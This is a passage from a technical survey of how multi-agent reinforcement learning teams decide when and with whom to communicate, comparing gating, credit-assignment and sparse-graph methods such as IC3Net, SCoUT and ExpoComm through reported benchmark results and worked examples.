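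The argument about large teams concerns fully cooperative tasks, and in that setting the gate learned almost nothing. The researchers recommend fixing it open in cooperative tasks because training is then faster, and they did so in their own traffic junction experiments. IC3Net's advantage over CommNet on that task therefore cannot come from selecting messages. The researchers attribute it to giving each agent an individual reward. The result doesn't rule out gates for bigger teams, because agents in the hunting game had little to gain from staying silent. Speaking carried no penalty, the prey's location was useful to every agent, and there were only a few senders to produce noise.

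Das and colleagues combined the gate with attention. They point out that softmax always leaks a little of an agent's message to everyone, which is a problem when some of the others are rivals, so an agent should first decide whether to speak and only then direct the message. They tested the combination in the hunting game with individual rewards that did not depend on how many other predators arrived. The figures are the average number of steps until the hunt ended:

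| | 3 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 9.1 | 13.1 | 76.5 |
| IC3Net | 8.9 | 13.0 | 52.4 |
| IC3Net with TarMAC's weights | 8.3 | 12.7 | 41.7 |
| The same, with two rounds | 7.2 | not given | 35.6 |

The gaps widen as the team grows, but the grid also grows from 25 cells to 400, so the table cannot separate the effects of team size and grid size. The ten-agent figure for IC3Net also proved fragile in a more recent attempt to reproduce it.

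G2ANet, another early system, decides for each pair of agents whether they should communicate. *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a hard step that makes this decision, then a soft step that weights the remaining messages. This avoids a limitation of using a single gate per sender, which must be open or closed to all receivers at once.

### Speaking only when beliefs differ

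IC3Net's gate learns from reward alone, with no built-in idea of why a message might be worth sending. *When to Communicate*, from August 2026, replaces it with a fixed rule. Two agents that have seen the same things have little to tell each other, and two that disagree about the state of the world have more. The method has three parts:

1. A small added layer turns each agent's hidden state into a belief, a list of eight probabilities that add up to 1. The eight categories have no preset meaning, and training shapes them through the agents' ordinary rewards.
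2. For each pair of agents, the system computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their beliefs from the previous step. This is the same measure of distance between distributions that Ding and colleagues use for influence.
3. Agent i communicates with agent j only if the divergence of i's belief from j's exceeds a threshold, ε.

The rule decides separately for each pair, so an agent can speak to one teammate and not to another. It also needs no REINFORCE training for the gate. But agent i has to know agent j's belief before it can apply the rule. A simulator can supply that belief without any communication. On real machines, every agent would have to send its eight-number belief to every other agent at every step. That is far less data than a hidden state of 128 numbers, but it uses just as many links.

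The direction of the comparison matters too. Suppose there are two categories instead of eight, and one agent is confident, with belief (0.9, 0.1), while another is undecided, with (0.5, 0.5). The divergence of the confident belief from the undecided one is 0.37, and the divergence of the undecided belief from the confident one is 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, and if agent i in the rule is the sender, the undecided agent speaks and the confident one stays silent, which is the opposite of what the team needs. The paper is also inconsistent about the start of each episode, when all beliefs are equal and the divergence is zero. Under the rule, no agent should speak then, but the paper describes it as a step on which every agent does.

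In the hunting game with five agents, IC3Net did slightly better than the belief gate at every threshold, with 27.2 steps and a success rate of 89 per cent. With ten agents on the larger grid, the results were as follows, averaged over five training runs:

| | Average steps (maximum 80) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 80.0 | 0% |
| CommNet | 80.0 | 0% |
| IC3Net | 75.3 | 31% |
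| Belief gate, ε = 0.1 | 75.5 | 28% |
| Belief gate, ε = 0.3 | 74.2 | 35% |
| Belief gate, ε = 0.5 | 73.8 | 42% |
| Belief gate, ε = 1.0 | 75.6 | 35% |

The best threshold, 0.5, beats IC3Net by 1.5 steps, which is within the variation between runs, and by 11 points of success, a more solid difference. However, 0.5 was picked as the best of four settings on the same runs used for the comparison, which biases the result in its favor. IC3Net was also the steadiest of all the gated versions by the paper's own measure, the spread of the communication rate over training, although the paper presents the belief gate as steadier.

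In a third experiment, three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. With a threshold of 1.0, the belief gate's average reward was about 12 points better than IC3Net's (−218 against −230). But the gate never closed in this experiment at any threshold, so the improvement must come from something else, perhaps the added layer's effect on the hidden states.

The IC3Net row may be the most useful finding. Singh and colleagues reported 52.4 steps for that setting, but *When to Communicate* got about 75 in all five runs and attributes the difference to unreported tuning in the original work. With that result, IC3Net's lead over CommNet, a broadcasting team with ten agents, shrinks from 24 steps to about 5. The gated team still found the prey more often, since CommNet never succeeded, but the gate's benefit seems to depend heavily on details of the training.

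The idea behind the belief gate predates deep learning in this field. Williamson, Gerding and Jennings, in *A Principled Information Valuation for Communications During Multi-Agent Coordination*, argued that if communication has a cost, agents should calculate its value and weigh that against the cost. The most similar recent method is *T2MAC* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024), in which each agent assigns a degree of belief to every action and keeps the remainder as uncertainty. The training algorithm measures how much a message reduces the receiver's uncertainty, labels the link "retain" if the drop exceeds a threshold and "cut" otherwise, and trains a network to predict the label. At run time, agents send messages only over the links this network selects.

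T2MAC can count a message as valuable even when it leaves the receiver with no preference between actions. For example, a car might have a belief of 0.6 for braking and 0 for going, with 0.4 left as uncertainty, and receive a message with 0.6 for going, 0 for braking and 0.4 uncertainty. T2MAC's rule for combining them gives the car a belief of 0.375 for each action and an uncertainty of 0.25. The car no longer prefers either action, but the message counts as valuable because the measured uncertainty has gone down. Under this formula, a message can never raise the receiver's uncertainty. A contradictory message may be worth hearing, but the measure does not distinguish a timely warning from a confident mistake.

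All these rules assume that a message is still useful when it arrives. *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays* (2026) reviews twenty selective methods and finds that most are designed for messages without delay, or do not work out how useful a late message is to its receiver. A car's position from three steps ago may be relevant by any of the tests above but no longer accurate.

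### Temporary groups in ATOC

ATOC combines a gate with a limit on who can hear. Despite the word "attentional" in the title of the paper, its attention unit is closer to IC3Net's gate than to TarMAC's weights. Jiang and Lu split each agent's policy network in two and put the communication in the middle:

1. The first half of the network turns the agent's observation into a "thought", a list of 128 numbers that encodes what the agent sees and what it is inclined to do.
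2. Every T steps (15 in the experiments), the attention unit, a small network, takes the agent's thought and outputs the probability that communication would help.
3. If the answer is yes, the agent becomes an initiator and picks at most m collaborators from the agents it can see. It prefers agents that no one has picked yet, then agents already in another group, then other initiators, and within each category it takes the nearest first.
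4. The group stays together for T steps. At each step, a communication channel takes in the members' thoughts and returns a new, integrated thought to each of them.
5. The second half of the policy network combines the agent's own thought with the integrated one and outputs the action.

The channel is a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the thoughts one after another, once in each direction, and learns what to keep and what to discard at each step. It is more flexible than a weighted mean, but unlike the mean, its output depends on the order of the senders. Jiang and Lu see this as a possible advantage, since fixed positions in the sequence could stand for fixed roles in the team.

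An agent can belong to two groups. It communicates through the first group's channel, then carries its updated thought into the second's, so information can spread beyond a single group.

To train the attention unit, the algorithm needs to know when communication helped. Jiang and Lu compute this with the critic, a network that estimates the future reward Q of an action in a given situation. For each group, the algorithm works out what every member does with the integrated thought and what it would have done with its own thought alone. The label is the average difference in value over the group G:

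ΔQ = (1/|G|) × Σ [Q(o_j, a_j) − Q(o_j, ā_j)]

Here o_j is member j's observation, a_j its action with communication and ā_j its action without. Suppose a group of three has values of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 with communication and 1.4, 1.5 and 0.7 without. Then ΔQ is 0.3. At the end of the episode, the algorithm rescales all the ΔQ values so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. If they ran from −0.1 to 0.4, this group's label is 0.8. The attention unit then learns to give a probability closer to 0.8 when the initiator has a similar thought.

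That label is based on the right comparison, whether these agents do better with messages than without, and training on it avoids the noise of REINFORCE. But the rescaling weakens it by making it relative to the other groups in the episode. The group that gained least from communicating gets the label 0 even if every group gained, and the group that lost least gets the label 1 even if every group lost. The gate therefore learns which situations need communication more than others, but cannot learn that communication is never worthwhile. The labels also come only from groups that formed, so an agent that wrongly stayed silent gets no direct correction.

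ATOC reduces both noise and traffic. If each of 100 agents started a group with five collaborators and ran its group's channel, the team would need 1,000 links per step (five in and five out for each initiator), compared with 9,900 for broadcasting. Wittner describes ATOC as turning a dense network into a sparse one.

The savings depend on the assumption that nearby teammates are the ones that matter. The attention unit learns when to communicate, but teammates are chosen by a fixed distance rule, so Das and colleagues class ATOC as a system without targeted communication. The rule suits Jiang and Lu's navigation task, where the agents competing for a landmark are the ones around it. It would work poorly in the search for coloured shapes, because the agent that has just passed over blue may be on the far side of the picture. Cars that see nothing, as in the harder version of the traffic junction,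 would have no way to choose teammates by distance.

More recent designs also learn which agents to message. *SCoUT* (2026), for instance, trains separate outputs for whether to send a message and whom to send it to, guided by temporary groups that it redraws every few steps.

### Redundancy inside the merged message

Weights, gates and groups all treat a message as a unit that a receiver either gets or doesn't. In *Revisiting Communication Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from the Dimensional Analysis Perspective*, Sun, He and colleagues (2025) studied the merged vector that the receiver ends up with. They examined trained versions of MASIA, in which every agent hears everyone, and SMS, which filters messages before sending them. In both, many positions of the merged vector carried overlapping information, so SMS's filtering had not removed the redundancy.

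They then set random positions of the merged vector to zero, without retraining, and measured how well the agents played. In both MASIA and SMS, the agents played better with some of the masked vectors than with the intact ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that certain positions hold information that harms the decision. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because each point in the test comes from a few games with one random mask, and among many such points some will beat the baseline by luck. How the finding relates to team size is also unclear, because the test used a StarCraft battle with only three units on the team.

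Sun and colleagues' remedy, DRMAC, provides better support. It has two parts. During training, a penalty pushes the positions of the merged vector to carry different information. A second network then takes the receiver's own observation and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each position. The receiver multiplies the merged vector by these numbers before it acts, which turns down the positions it doesn't need at that moment. Removing either part made the results worse.

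DRMAC learned faster or reached better results than TarMAC, SMS, MASIA and MAIC in almost all of eight cooperative tasks. Adding it to TarMAC, MASIA and SMS improved each of them, which suggests that their own ways of selecting messages could be improved. In DRMAC, every agent broadcasts at every step, with no gate or group, yet the team still beat one that filtered messages before sending them. At the scale of these tasks, teaching receivers to pick out the right positions of a merged vector seems to help more than teaching senders when not to send.

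## The case that the training signal is at fault

Singh and colleagues blame much of the trouble in large teams on the shared reward, which leaves agents unable to learn which messages to send or how to act on the ones they receive. If they are right, agents can keep broadcasting, but the training algorithm should score them differently. Having agents hear fewer messages would make sense if irrelevant messages were the cause.

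### One score for many agents

Suppose ten cars approach a set of junctions in five pairs, with the cars in each pair about to cross paths. Car A broadcasts its position and might hit car B. They collide 10 per cent of the time if A's message is clear and 30 per cent if it is garbled. Each of the other four pairs collides 10 per cent of the time whatever A sends. The team loses 10 points for each collision.

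A clear message is therefore worth 2 points on average, but in any one episode the team may lose 10 or 20 points because of cars that A had no effect on. An algorithm that learns from the team's score may discourage A's clear message after an episode in which it prevented a crash, and encourage a garbled one after a lucky episode. These errors cancel out eventually, but this can take a long time.

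Suppose the algorithm needs enough episodes for the 2-point difference to reach twice its standard error. If it scores only collisions between A and B, it needs about 30 episodes with a clear message and 30 with a garbled one, however many cars there are. If it uses the team's total score, it needs about 102 of each with ten cars and 912 of each with a hundred. Dividing the total score by the number of cars doesn't help, because it shrinks the difference and the noise equally.

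In practice all the agents learn at once, so the meaning of A's message also changes while B is learning to read it. *Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (Chaudhuri and Ghosh, 2026) points out that in teams of language models, a shared score rewards a message that contributed nothing as much as the one that contained the answer.

### How fast the noise grows

Many of these systems train with policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE. The gradient gives the size and direction of each change to the policy, and its variance measures how noisy the learning signal is.

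Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, compared two signals for the same agent. One uses the value of the whole team's joint action. The other uses the value of the agent's own action, averaged over what its teammates might do. They proved that the first exceeds the second in variance by at most

(N − 1) × (ε × B)² / (1 − γ²)

Here ε is the most that any one agent's choice of action can change the team's expected reward, compared with its usual behaviour. B is the most that a small change in the agent's parameters can alter the log-probability of its actions, and γ, which is below 1, is the discount on later rewards. The formula gives an upper limit, so the noise can grow in proportion to the team but need not.

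Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, measured how gradient variance grows with team size in a simple game. Each of N agents places one unit of demand on one of N resources, and they all share the cost of congestion. The variance of an agent's gradient rose from 8.9 with five agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. The variance grew about 640-fold while the team grew 300-fold, a little faster than in proportion to team size.

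Yang and Liu also trained agents to send computing jobs to servers. With two agents, two standard methods did about as well as theirs. With ten, the standard methods scored about −29 and Yang and Liu's scored −9.7, even though the standard methods had trained for 2.5 times as many episodes. These agents exchange no messages, so irrelevant messages cannot explain the gap. But Yang and Liu's method also uses a mathematical model of an efficient system to guide each agent, so some of its lead may come from that model rather than from lower noise.

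A shared reward can also fail in a way that variance does not capture. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) analyses a cooperative game with two actions per agent, in which the chance that a training step goes in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents, even though the variance also falls. A game where the team scores only if every agent picks the correct one of two actions shows why. Untrained agents that pick at random succeed once in 1,024 tries in a team of ten and about once in a million in a team of twenty. They learn nothing from the other tries about which action is correct.

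The evidence from complete tasks is mixed. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) found that credit assignment can make large teams coordinate worse than small ones. But *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) compared team and individual rewards in Space Invaders and found that the choice made little difference. The agents could see the whole game, so that experiment does not test whether they can learn to communicate.

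Poor results in large teams don't show which of the two accounts is right, because learning would slow down as the team grows under both. A team of 100 needs 16 times as many samples as a team of ten in the dilution model, and about nine times as many in the example with the paired cars. To tell the accounts apart, an experiment has to change the reward while keeping the messages the same.

### IC3Net's test with blind cars

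Singh and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with blind cars on the traffic junction. They held IC3Net's gate open because cooperative agents almost always choose to speak. With the gate open, IC3Net broadcasts as CommNet does.

The main remaining difference was the reward. CommNet trained on the average reward of all the cars. IC3Net trained each car on the penalties for its own collisions and delays. Singh and colleagues also trained cars without messages under both kinds of reward. The table gives the share of episodes without a collision, averaged over five runs:

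| | Easy (up to 5 cars) | Medium (up to 10) | Hard (up to 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages, shared reward | 30.2% | 3.4% | 47.0% |
| No messages, individual rewards | 29.8% | 3.4% | 35.0% |
| CommNet (broadcast, shared reward) | 93.0% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| IC3Net (broadcast, individual rewards) | 93.0% | 89.3% | 72.4% |

Individual rewards made no difference on the easy level, as one would expect if five cars add little noise to each other's scores, but they raised success by 35 points on the medium level and by 22 on the hard one. On those two levels the cars received as many irrelevant messages as before, with the same weight.

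On the hard level, CommNet did barely better than the same cars without messages, 50.2 per cent against 47.0. Jiang and Lu describe this pattern and attribute it to irrelevant messages, but here changing the reward was enough to make the messages useful.

Individual rewards helped only when the cars could communicate, so they did not simply make the task easier. On the hard level, they lowered success from 47 to 35 per cent for cars without messages. Singh and colleagues suggest that cars that can't communicate learn more from the team's overall result.

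A car can learn to send good messages even when it is scored only on its own driving, because backpropagation carries each receiver's error back to the senders. Car B's score therefore corrects the messages B received, and a crash between two distant cars no longer affects that correction.

This repair is only partial because a plain mean gives every sender the same weight, so the error from B's crash reaches all of them with equal strength. The individual reward shows which receiver did badly, but not which message misled it.

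The same design worked in the hunting game, where a team with individual rewards and its gate held open needed 50.2 steps, compared with 52.4 for a team with a working gate. This fits the idea that the reward mattered more than the gate.

### How far the result carries

The differences are large compared with the variation between runs, but that variation is also large, at 14 points either way for CommNet on the medium level and 10 for IC3Net on the hard one. Singh and colleagues trained with REINFORCE, an old and noisy method. Newer algorithms reduce the noise in other ways, so individual rewards might help them less.

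The teams were also small. The hard level allows up to 20 cars, but they arrive slowly. At the end of training, each of the eight entry points produces a new car with probability 0.05 per step, or 0.4 cars per step in all. A car that needs 18 steps to cross the grid would share the road with only about six others. The medium level receives 0.8 cars per step on a smaller grid, which is why cars without messages do so much worse on it. The experiment therefore compares teams of about ten cars and provides little evidence about teams of a hundred.

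Other groups' results fit this explanation less well. Sukhbaatar and colleagues' blind CommNet cars succeeded 90 per cent of the time on a grid the size of the medium level, with the same limit of ten cars, whereas Singh and colleagues got 54.3 per cent. If the first figure is right, a shared reward is no great obstacle to ten cars, and something else held CommNet back in the later training runs. The evidence for the easy level is firmer. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) reports 30.3 per cent success without messages and 97.0 per cent with them.

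Ding and colleagues tested IC3Net on their own versions of the medium and hard levels:

| | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 79.2% | 48.1% |
| IC3Net | 78.1% | 40.5% |
| TarMAC | above 97% | 89.2% |

In these runs, messages helped TarMAC a great deal but didn't help IC3Net. The high score without communication on the medium level suggests that these cars could see their surroundings, so these runs don't repeat the blind test. They still show that IC3Net's advantage depends on the setting and that attention can help where individual rewards don't.

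*Multi-Agent Game Abstraction via Graph Attention Neural Network* (2019), which introduced G2ANet, followed Singh and colleagues' setting more closely. Over ten runs, G2ANet's attention-based design beat IC3Net by about 6 points on the easy level, 7 on the medium and 11 on the hard. Better selection thus seems to help even when agents already receive individual rewards. On the two harder levels, though, the gap between G2ANet and IC3Net was smaller than the gap between IC3Net and CommNet.

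### Comparing with what would have happened otherwise

Only some tasks provide individual rewards. A collision can clearly be attributed to the two cars involved, but there is no obvious way to divide the score when 50 agents push one heavy ball. Individual rewards can also conflict with the team's goal, since a car scored only on its own collisions and delays has no reason to wait so that several others can pass.

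Counterfactual credit keeps the shared reward and works out each agent's part in it. The best-known version, COMA, uses a critic that takes in the full state and everyone's actions. For each agent n, the algorithm computes

credit = Q(everyone's actions) − Σ π(a′) × Q(the same actions, but with n doing a′)

The sum runs over every action a′ that agent n could have taken, weighted by π, the probability of that action. Suppose the critic estimates a value of 8 if a car brakes and 2 if it goes, with all the other cars' actions fixed, and the car brakes half the time. The sum is 5, so braking gets a credit of +3 and going gets −3. If a crash between two distant cars then lowers both values by 10, the sum falls to −5 and the credits don't change.

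Kuba and colleagues proved that, if the critic is exact, this removes the team size from their limit on the extra variance. Yang and Liu object that such methods still draw each agent's signal from the shared return, so the noise keeps growing with the team. Both claims can be true because a real critic has to learn its estimates from the same noisy team scores.

*Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) drops the terms for teammates whose future rewards an agent does not affect, which leaves fewer sources of noise. This applies the idea of relevance to rewards instead of messages.

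Su, Adams and Beling (2020), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Graph Convolution Communication*, tested counterfactual credit and communication separately and together. Their cars saw the three-by-three block around them. They also trained on a harder version of the hard level, with twice the arrival rate:

| | Hard | Hard, with twice the arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual credit, no messages | 99.1% | 99.1% |
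| Messages, no counterfactual credit | 98.6% | 94.3% |
| Both | 99.6% | 99.3% |

Cars with a good training signal and no messages did almost perfectly. In Das and colleagues' experiments, cars with the same field of view and no messages scored only 74.1 per cent on the hard level. The two groups' training differed in many ways, but the contrast suggests that a no-communication baseline can look weak because of how it was trained, which makes any messaging system seem more valuable than it is.

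As traffic grew denser, the version with messages but no counterfactual credit lost 4 points, while the other two versions hardly changed. That supports the credit explanation, but the version without counterfactual credit also used a different learning algorithm, independent Q-learning, so the credit rule was not the only change. Its cars also exchanged messages by attention along chosen links, not by plain broadcast.

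In Su and colleagues' second task, six machines on a production line earned a joint profit. Each machine saw only its own condition and had to decide when to produce, stop or undergo maintenance. When the starting conditions varied, machines trained with counterfactual credit but no messages failed, and those with messages but no counterfactual credit settled on mediocre policies. Only machines with both learned to cooperate well, so they needed information from each other as well as a clear learning signal.

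### How SCoUT credits a single message

COMA assigns credit to actions. A message is harder to credit because it has no effect until a teammate acts on it, perhaps together with several others. *Learning to Communicate Using Counterfactual Reasoning* (Vanneste and De Schepper, 2020) applies counterfactual credit to messages. The exact calculation takes a lot of computation with many agents, so the paper proposes two approximations. *SCoUT* (March 2026) uses this approach in teams of a hundred agents.

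The *SCoUT* paper starts by counting the possible communication graphs. Each of the N(N − 1) links in a team of N agents can be on or off at every step, so there are 2^(N(N−1)) possible graphs. That is 64 for three agents, 1,048,576 for five, and about 10²⁷ for ten. SCoUT reduces this number by letting each agent send to at most one recipient per step. Five agents, each choosing silence or one of five addresses (including its own), have 7,776 possible patterns. SCoUT then guides the remaining choices during training.

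1. Each agent updates a hidden state of 64 numbers from its observation and the messages it received at the last step. From this it computes a message of 96 numbers and a separate description of itself for forming groups.
2. Every K steps (10 in the experiments), the algorithm compares each agent's description with a set of learned reference points, one per group. It draws a soft assignment, which gives the agent a share in every group, with the shares adding up to 1.
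3. For each pair of agents, it multiplies their shares group by group and adds up the products. An agent with shares (0.8, 0.2) has an affinity of 0.62 with a teammate at (0.7, 0.3) and 0.26 with one at (0.1, 0.9). These affinities stay fixed until the next regrouping.
4. At each step the policy has three outputs, or heads. The first picks an action in the world, the second decides whether to send a message, and the third picks the recipient. Training adds the logarithm of the affinity to each recipient's score. If the scores are otherwise equal, the first teammate in step 3 is about 2.4 times as likely to get the message as the second.
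5. Each agent has a mailbox, where messages arrive one step later. If there are several, a softmax weights them by how well they match the recipient's own message vector. An empty mailbox is a list of zeros.
6. A critic estimates one value for each group from the full state, and each agent's baseline is a mean of these values weighted by its shares. For 100 agents in 20 groups, the critic has 20 outputs instead of 100.

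The credit for a message comes from a second critic. It predicts the future reward from the state and the recipient's mailbox, once with the message and once without it:

credit for sending = V(mailbox with the message) − V(mailbox without it)

Suppose a mailbox holds three messages with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Removing the first rescales the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. If the critic predicts 4.0 with all three messages and 3.2 without the first, the first sender gets a credit of 0.8 for sending. Everything else is the same in both predictions, so the luck of distant agents cancels out, as it does in COMA.

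SCoUT credits the choice of recipient separately, using the predicted usefulness of writing to the chosen teammate minus the average over all possible recipients. It also shapes the groups so that agents with high predicted usefulness to one another tend to end up together. After training, SCoUT discards the groups and both critics, and each agent runs only its own policy.

A learned critic predicts the difference, and the prediction can be wrong. The difference also undervalues messages that overlap. If two pursuers report the same target to a teammate, removing either report changes little, so both get almost no credit although the teammate needed one of them. The paper acknowledges that its rule does not capture such interactions. Overlap is likely to be common in large teams, where several agents often see the same thing.

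### The Pursuit ablations

The *SCoUT* experiments include a task called Pursuit, in which a team chases randomly moving evaders on a grid. Pursuers catch an evader by occupying every free cell next to it, which takes four of them in the open, three along a wall and two in a corner. Each pursuer sees a seven-by-seven patch, and only those who take part in a catch are rewarded. To find out which parts of the method matter, the researchers removed one at a time and trained again at each team size. The table gives the percentage of evaders caught within 500 steps:

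| Pursuers | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoUT | 94 | 93 | 89 | 90 | 88 |
| Without the counterfactual signal | 72 | 18 | 28 | 29 | 58 |
| Without grouping | 57 | 10 | 14 | 37 | 41 |

In the second row, each agent still chooses one recipient, with the same bias towards its group. But the agents learn those choices from the ordinary advantage, an estimate of how much better the results were than expected, which does not single out individual messages. This change alone lowers the catch rate from 93 to 18 per cent with 40 pursuers, and from 88 to 58 per cent with 100.

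The third row is harder to interpret, because removing the groups also removes the group-based critic in step 6. The drop from 93 to 10 per cent with 40 pursuers could come from worse choices of recipient, worse value estimates, or both.

The damage does not grow steadily with team size, although a simple account of credit noise predicts that it would. Without the counterfactual signal, 100 pursuers did far better than 40. The grid grows more slowly than the team, so the larger team has about 40 per cent more pursuers per cell and may make more catches by chance. Results without this signal also vary widely, with a spread of 20 points or more at four of the five team sizes. That spread comes from 20 evaluation seeds for each trained policy, so it may not reflect how much training runs differ.

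The Pursuit test shows that SCoUT's agents fail without a good training signal for their messages. It does not include a team that sends no messages, so it doesn't show whether the agents would have done better without communicating.

### Selection and credit in the same system

Supporters of the irrelevance account can reply that SCoUT also restricts who hears what. With 100 pursuers, the team sends at most 100 messages per step, against 9,900 for broadcasting, and each pursuer receives at most one on average. The groups also affect who receives these messages, since about 40 per cent stay within a group, compared with 5 per cent under random grouping. SCoUT's success fits the view that agents need to hear less and the view that they need better credit equally well. The same applies to its strong results in Battle, a combat game.

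The ablation without the counterfactual signal weakens this reply but doesn't refute it. Those agents also received at most one message each on average, so they failed without being flooded. But a single message from the wrong sender is still irrelevant, and the counterfactual signal trains agents to pick the right recipient. In SCoUT, better credit works partly by improving selection. The two explanations may be harder to separate than either side suggests, since agents can't learn to select messages without some signal about which ones were useful.

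Chaudhuri and Ghosh avoid this overlap by delivering every message to the same listener. Two to six language-model agents each see one picture of a scene and write a short message. The listener sees no pictures and answers a question from the messages alone. Only the method for training the speakers changed between the following runs, which the researchers scored on questions that require the pictures:

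| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 28.7% |
| Shared credit | 34.7% |
| Shared credit plus a leave-one-out term | 35.2% |
| Substitution credit | 21.9% |
| One model that sees every picture | 38.7% |

The leave-one-out term compares the listener's success with and without a speaker's message, much as SCoUT does. Training with it improved on shared credit by only half a point, and the resulting messages averaged 108 words against an intended limit of 60. Substitution credit compares a message with others that the same speaker wrote for the same question. The team did worse with it than with no training. Substitution credit follows a method called C3. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists C3 as the only method in its collection that estimates counterfactual credit for individual messages.

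With so few speakers, there was little noise for better credit to remove, so the small gain is not evidence against the credit explanation in large teams. The same experiments show how a shared reward can mislead. Adding training questions that the listener could answer without any pictures lowered the leave-one-out team's score from 35.2 to 27.2 per cent. On those questions, the speakers earned rewards for successes that their messages had not caused.

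IC3Net's test is still the closest to a fair comparison for broadcasting agents, but it stops at 20 cars. To settle the question for larger teams, researchers would need to train 50 or 100 agents that all receive the same plain mean of the messages, once with a shared reward and once with individual or counterfactual credit. If the second team used its messages well, irrelevant messages could not be the main obstacle. If it still failed, better credit would not be enough without some way to select messages.

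## The case for spreading information over a sparse network

A team can avoid having to learn which messages to select by spreading information to every agent instead. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exponential Topology-Enabled Scalable Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that every agent in a large team should end up with information about the whole situation. They argue that broadcasting fails because it sends this information over N(N − 1) links at every step. Their method, ExpoComm, passes it along a sparse network with a fixed pattern.

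Li and colleagues give two reasons for not learning whom to listen to. Useful teammates become harder to identify as the number of candidates grows. Training also takes a lot of computing resources when the algorithm considers every pair of agents. The researchers left out runs of rival methods that needed more than 40 gigabytes of graphics memory.

Jiang and Lu treat a message from the far side of the map as noise, whereas Li and colleagues treat it as part of a wider picture that an agent with a narrow view lacks.

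### Exponential graphs

Li and colleagues want a communication graph with few links and a small diameter, the largest number of relays between any two agents. They borrowed the pattern from distributed machine learning, where computers training copies of one model use it to synchronise their updates.

An exponential graph arranges N agents in a circle in random order. In the static version, each agent sends to the agents 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places ahead, up to the largest power of two no greater than N − 1. In a team of 100, the distances are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, so each agent sends to seven peers and the team uses 700 links per step. (A formula in the paper gives 600 because it counts one distance fewer than the paper's definition.) In the one-peer version, each agent uses one distance per step and cycles through all seven, so the team uses 100 links per step.

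Suppose agent 0 in the one-peer version sees something important. Agent 1 has the news after one step, agents 2 and 3 after two, and agents 4 to 7 after three. The number of informed agents doubles at each step, so all 100 have the news after seven. Agent 77 gets it through agents 1, 5 and 13, because 77 = 1 + 4 + 8 + 64. The static version is faster because agents use every distance at every step.

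| Team of 100 | Messages sent per agent | Links per step | Steps to reach everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | 99 | 9,900 | 1 |
| Static exponential graph | 7 | 700 | 5 |
| One-peer exponential graph | 1 | 100 | 7 |

A team of 200 needs just one more distance, 128. The one-peer version then uses 200 links per step, against 39,800 for broadcasting.

### How the agents merge what they relay

In ExpoComm, an agent doesn't forward a copy of each message it receives, because it would soon be passing on a hundred of them.

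1. Each agent updates its memory of its own observations.
2. It merges its previous message with those it received at the last step, which gives its new message. The static version does this with attention, and the one-peer version with a recurrent network that keeps a running summary.
3. It sends the new message to its peers for that step.
4. It chooses an action from its own memory and the new message.

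A sparse network does not prevent dilution on its own. If 128 agents used the one-peer graph and each simply averaged its own vector with the one it received, every agent would hold the exact mean of all 128 starting vectors after seven steps. CommNet produces nearly the same result in one step, so any improvement has to come from what the agents learn to keep when they merge vectors.

The sparse network keeps merging messages simple because each agent has few peers. An agent has five peers in a team of 20 and seven in a team of 100, so its attention weights shouldn't flatten much as the team grows.

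Li and colleagues doubt that reward alone can teach agents what to put in these messages, so they add an auxiliary loss, a second training target with a weight of 0.1. If the simulator provides a compact description of the global state, s, a small extra network f has to reconstruct it from each agent's message m_i:

auxiliary loss = average of (s − f(m_i))²

The team discards f after training. If there is no compact description, the algorithm compares messages with each other. It trains messages that different agents send at the same step to be similar, and messages sent at steps further apart than the graph's diameter to be different. A message can meet both requirements by reflecting what is happening to the whole team at that moment.

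This loss also bears on the credit problem because it gives the training algorithm a measure of how informative each message is without involving the noisy team score. Results got worse when Li and colleagues removed the loss or the memory, and they warn that messages without the loss can harm decisions. In *Sparse Topology-Aware Pairwise Scoring for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Liang and colleagues (2026) similarly justify such a loss on the grounds that agents trained with reward alone may settle on sending zeros or noise.

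### Delay and compression

Relaying information between agents delays it. With 20 cars on the hard traffic junction, the one-peer version would need up to five steps to send a car's location to every other car, and the car could have moved five cells by then. A car's position on the circle is also unrelated to its location on the map, so two cars about to collide are no more likely to have a direct link than two cars at opposite ends of the grid.

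Relaying also compresses information. The networks in these experiments use hidden vectors of 64 numbers, too few to give each of 100 agents its own position. The version of the loss that compares messages rewards agents for sending similar ones, so it favours facts about the whole team over facts that only one receiver needs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ExpoComm may do less well where particular agents need particular messages.

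### Tests with 20 to 100 agents

Li and colleagues tested ExpoComm in twelve scenarios. Six came from MAgent, a grid world for large teams. In its Battle task, two teams try to eliminate each other, and the learning team has 20, 42 or 64 agents. In Adversarial Pursuit, 25, 45 or 61 agents try to tag opponents that run away.

The other six came from three Infrastructure Management Planning tasks, each run with teams of 50 and 100 agents. Each agent looks after one component of a structure and can inspect it, repair it or do nothing. The aim is to keep both the risk of failure and the cost low. Two of the tasks involve systems that work as long as enough of their components do. In one of them, the components' wear is correlated, so one agent's inspection gives evidence about other agents' components. The third task is managing an offshore wind farm.

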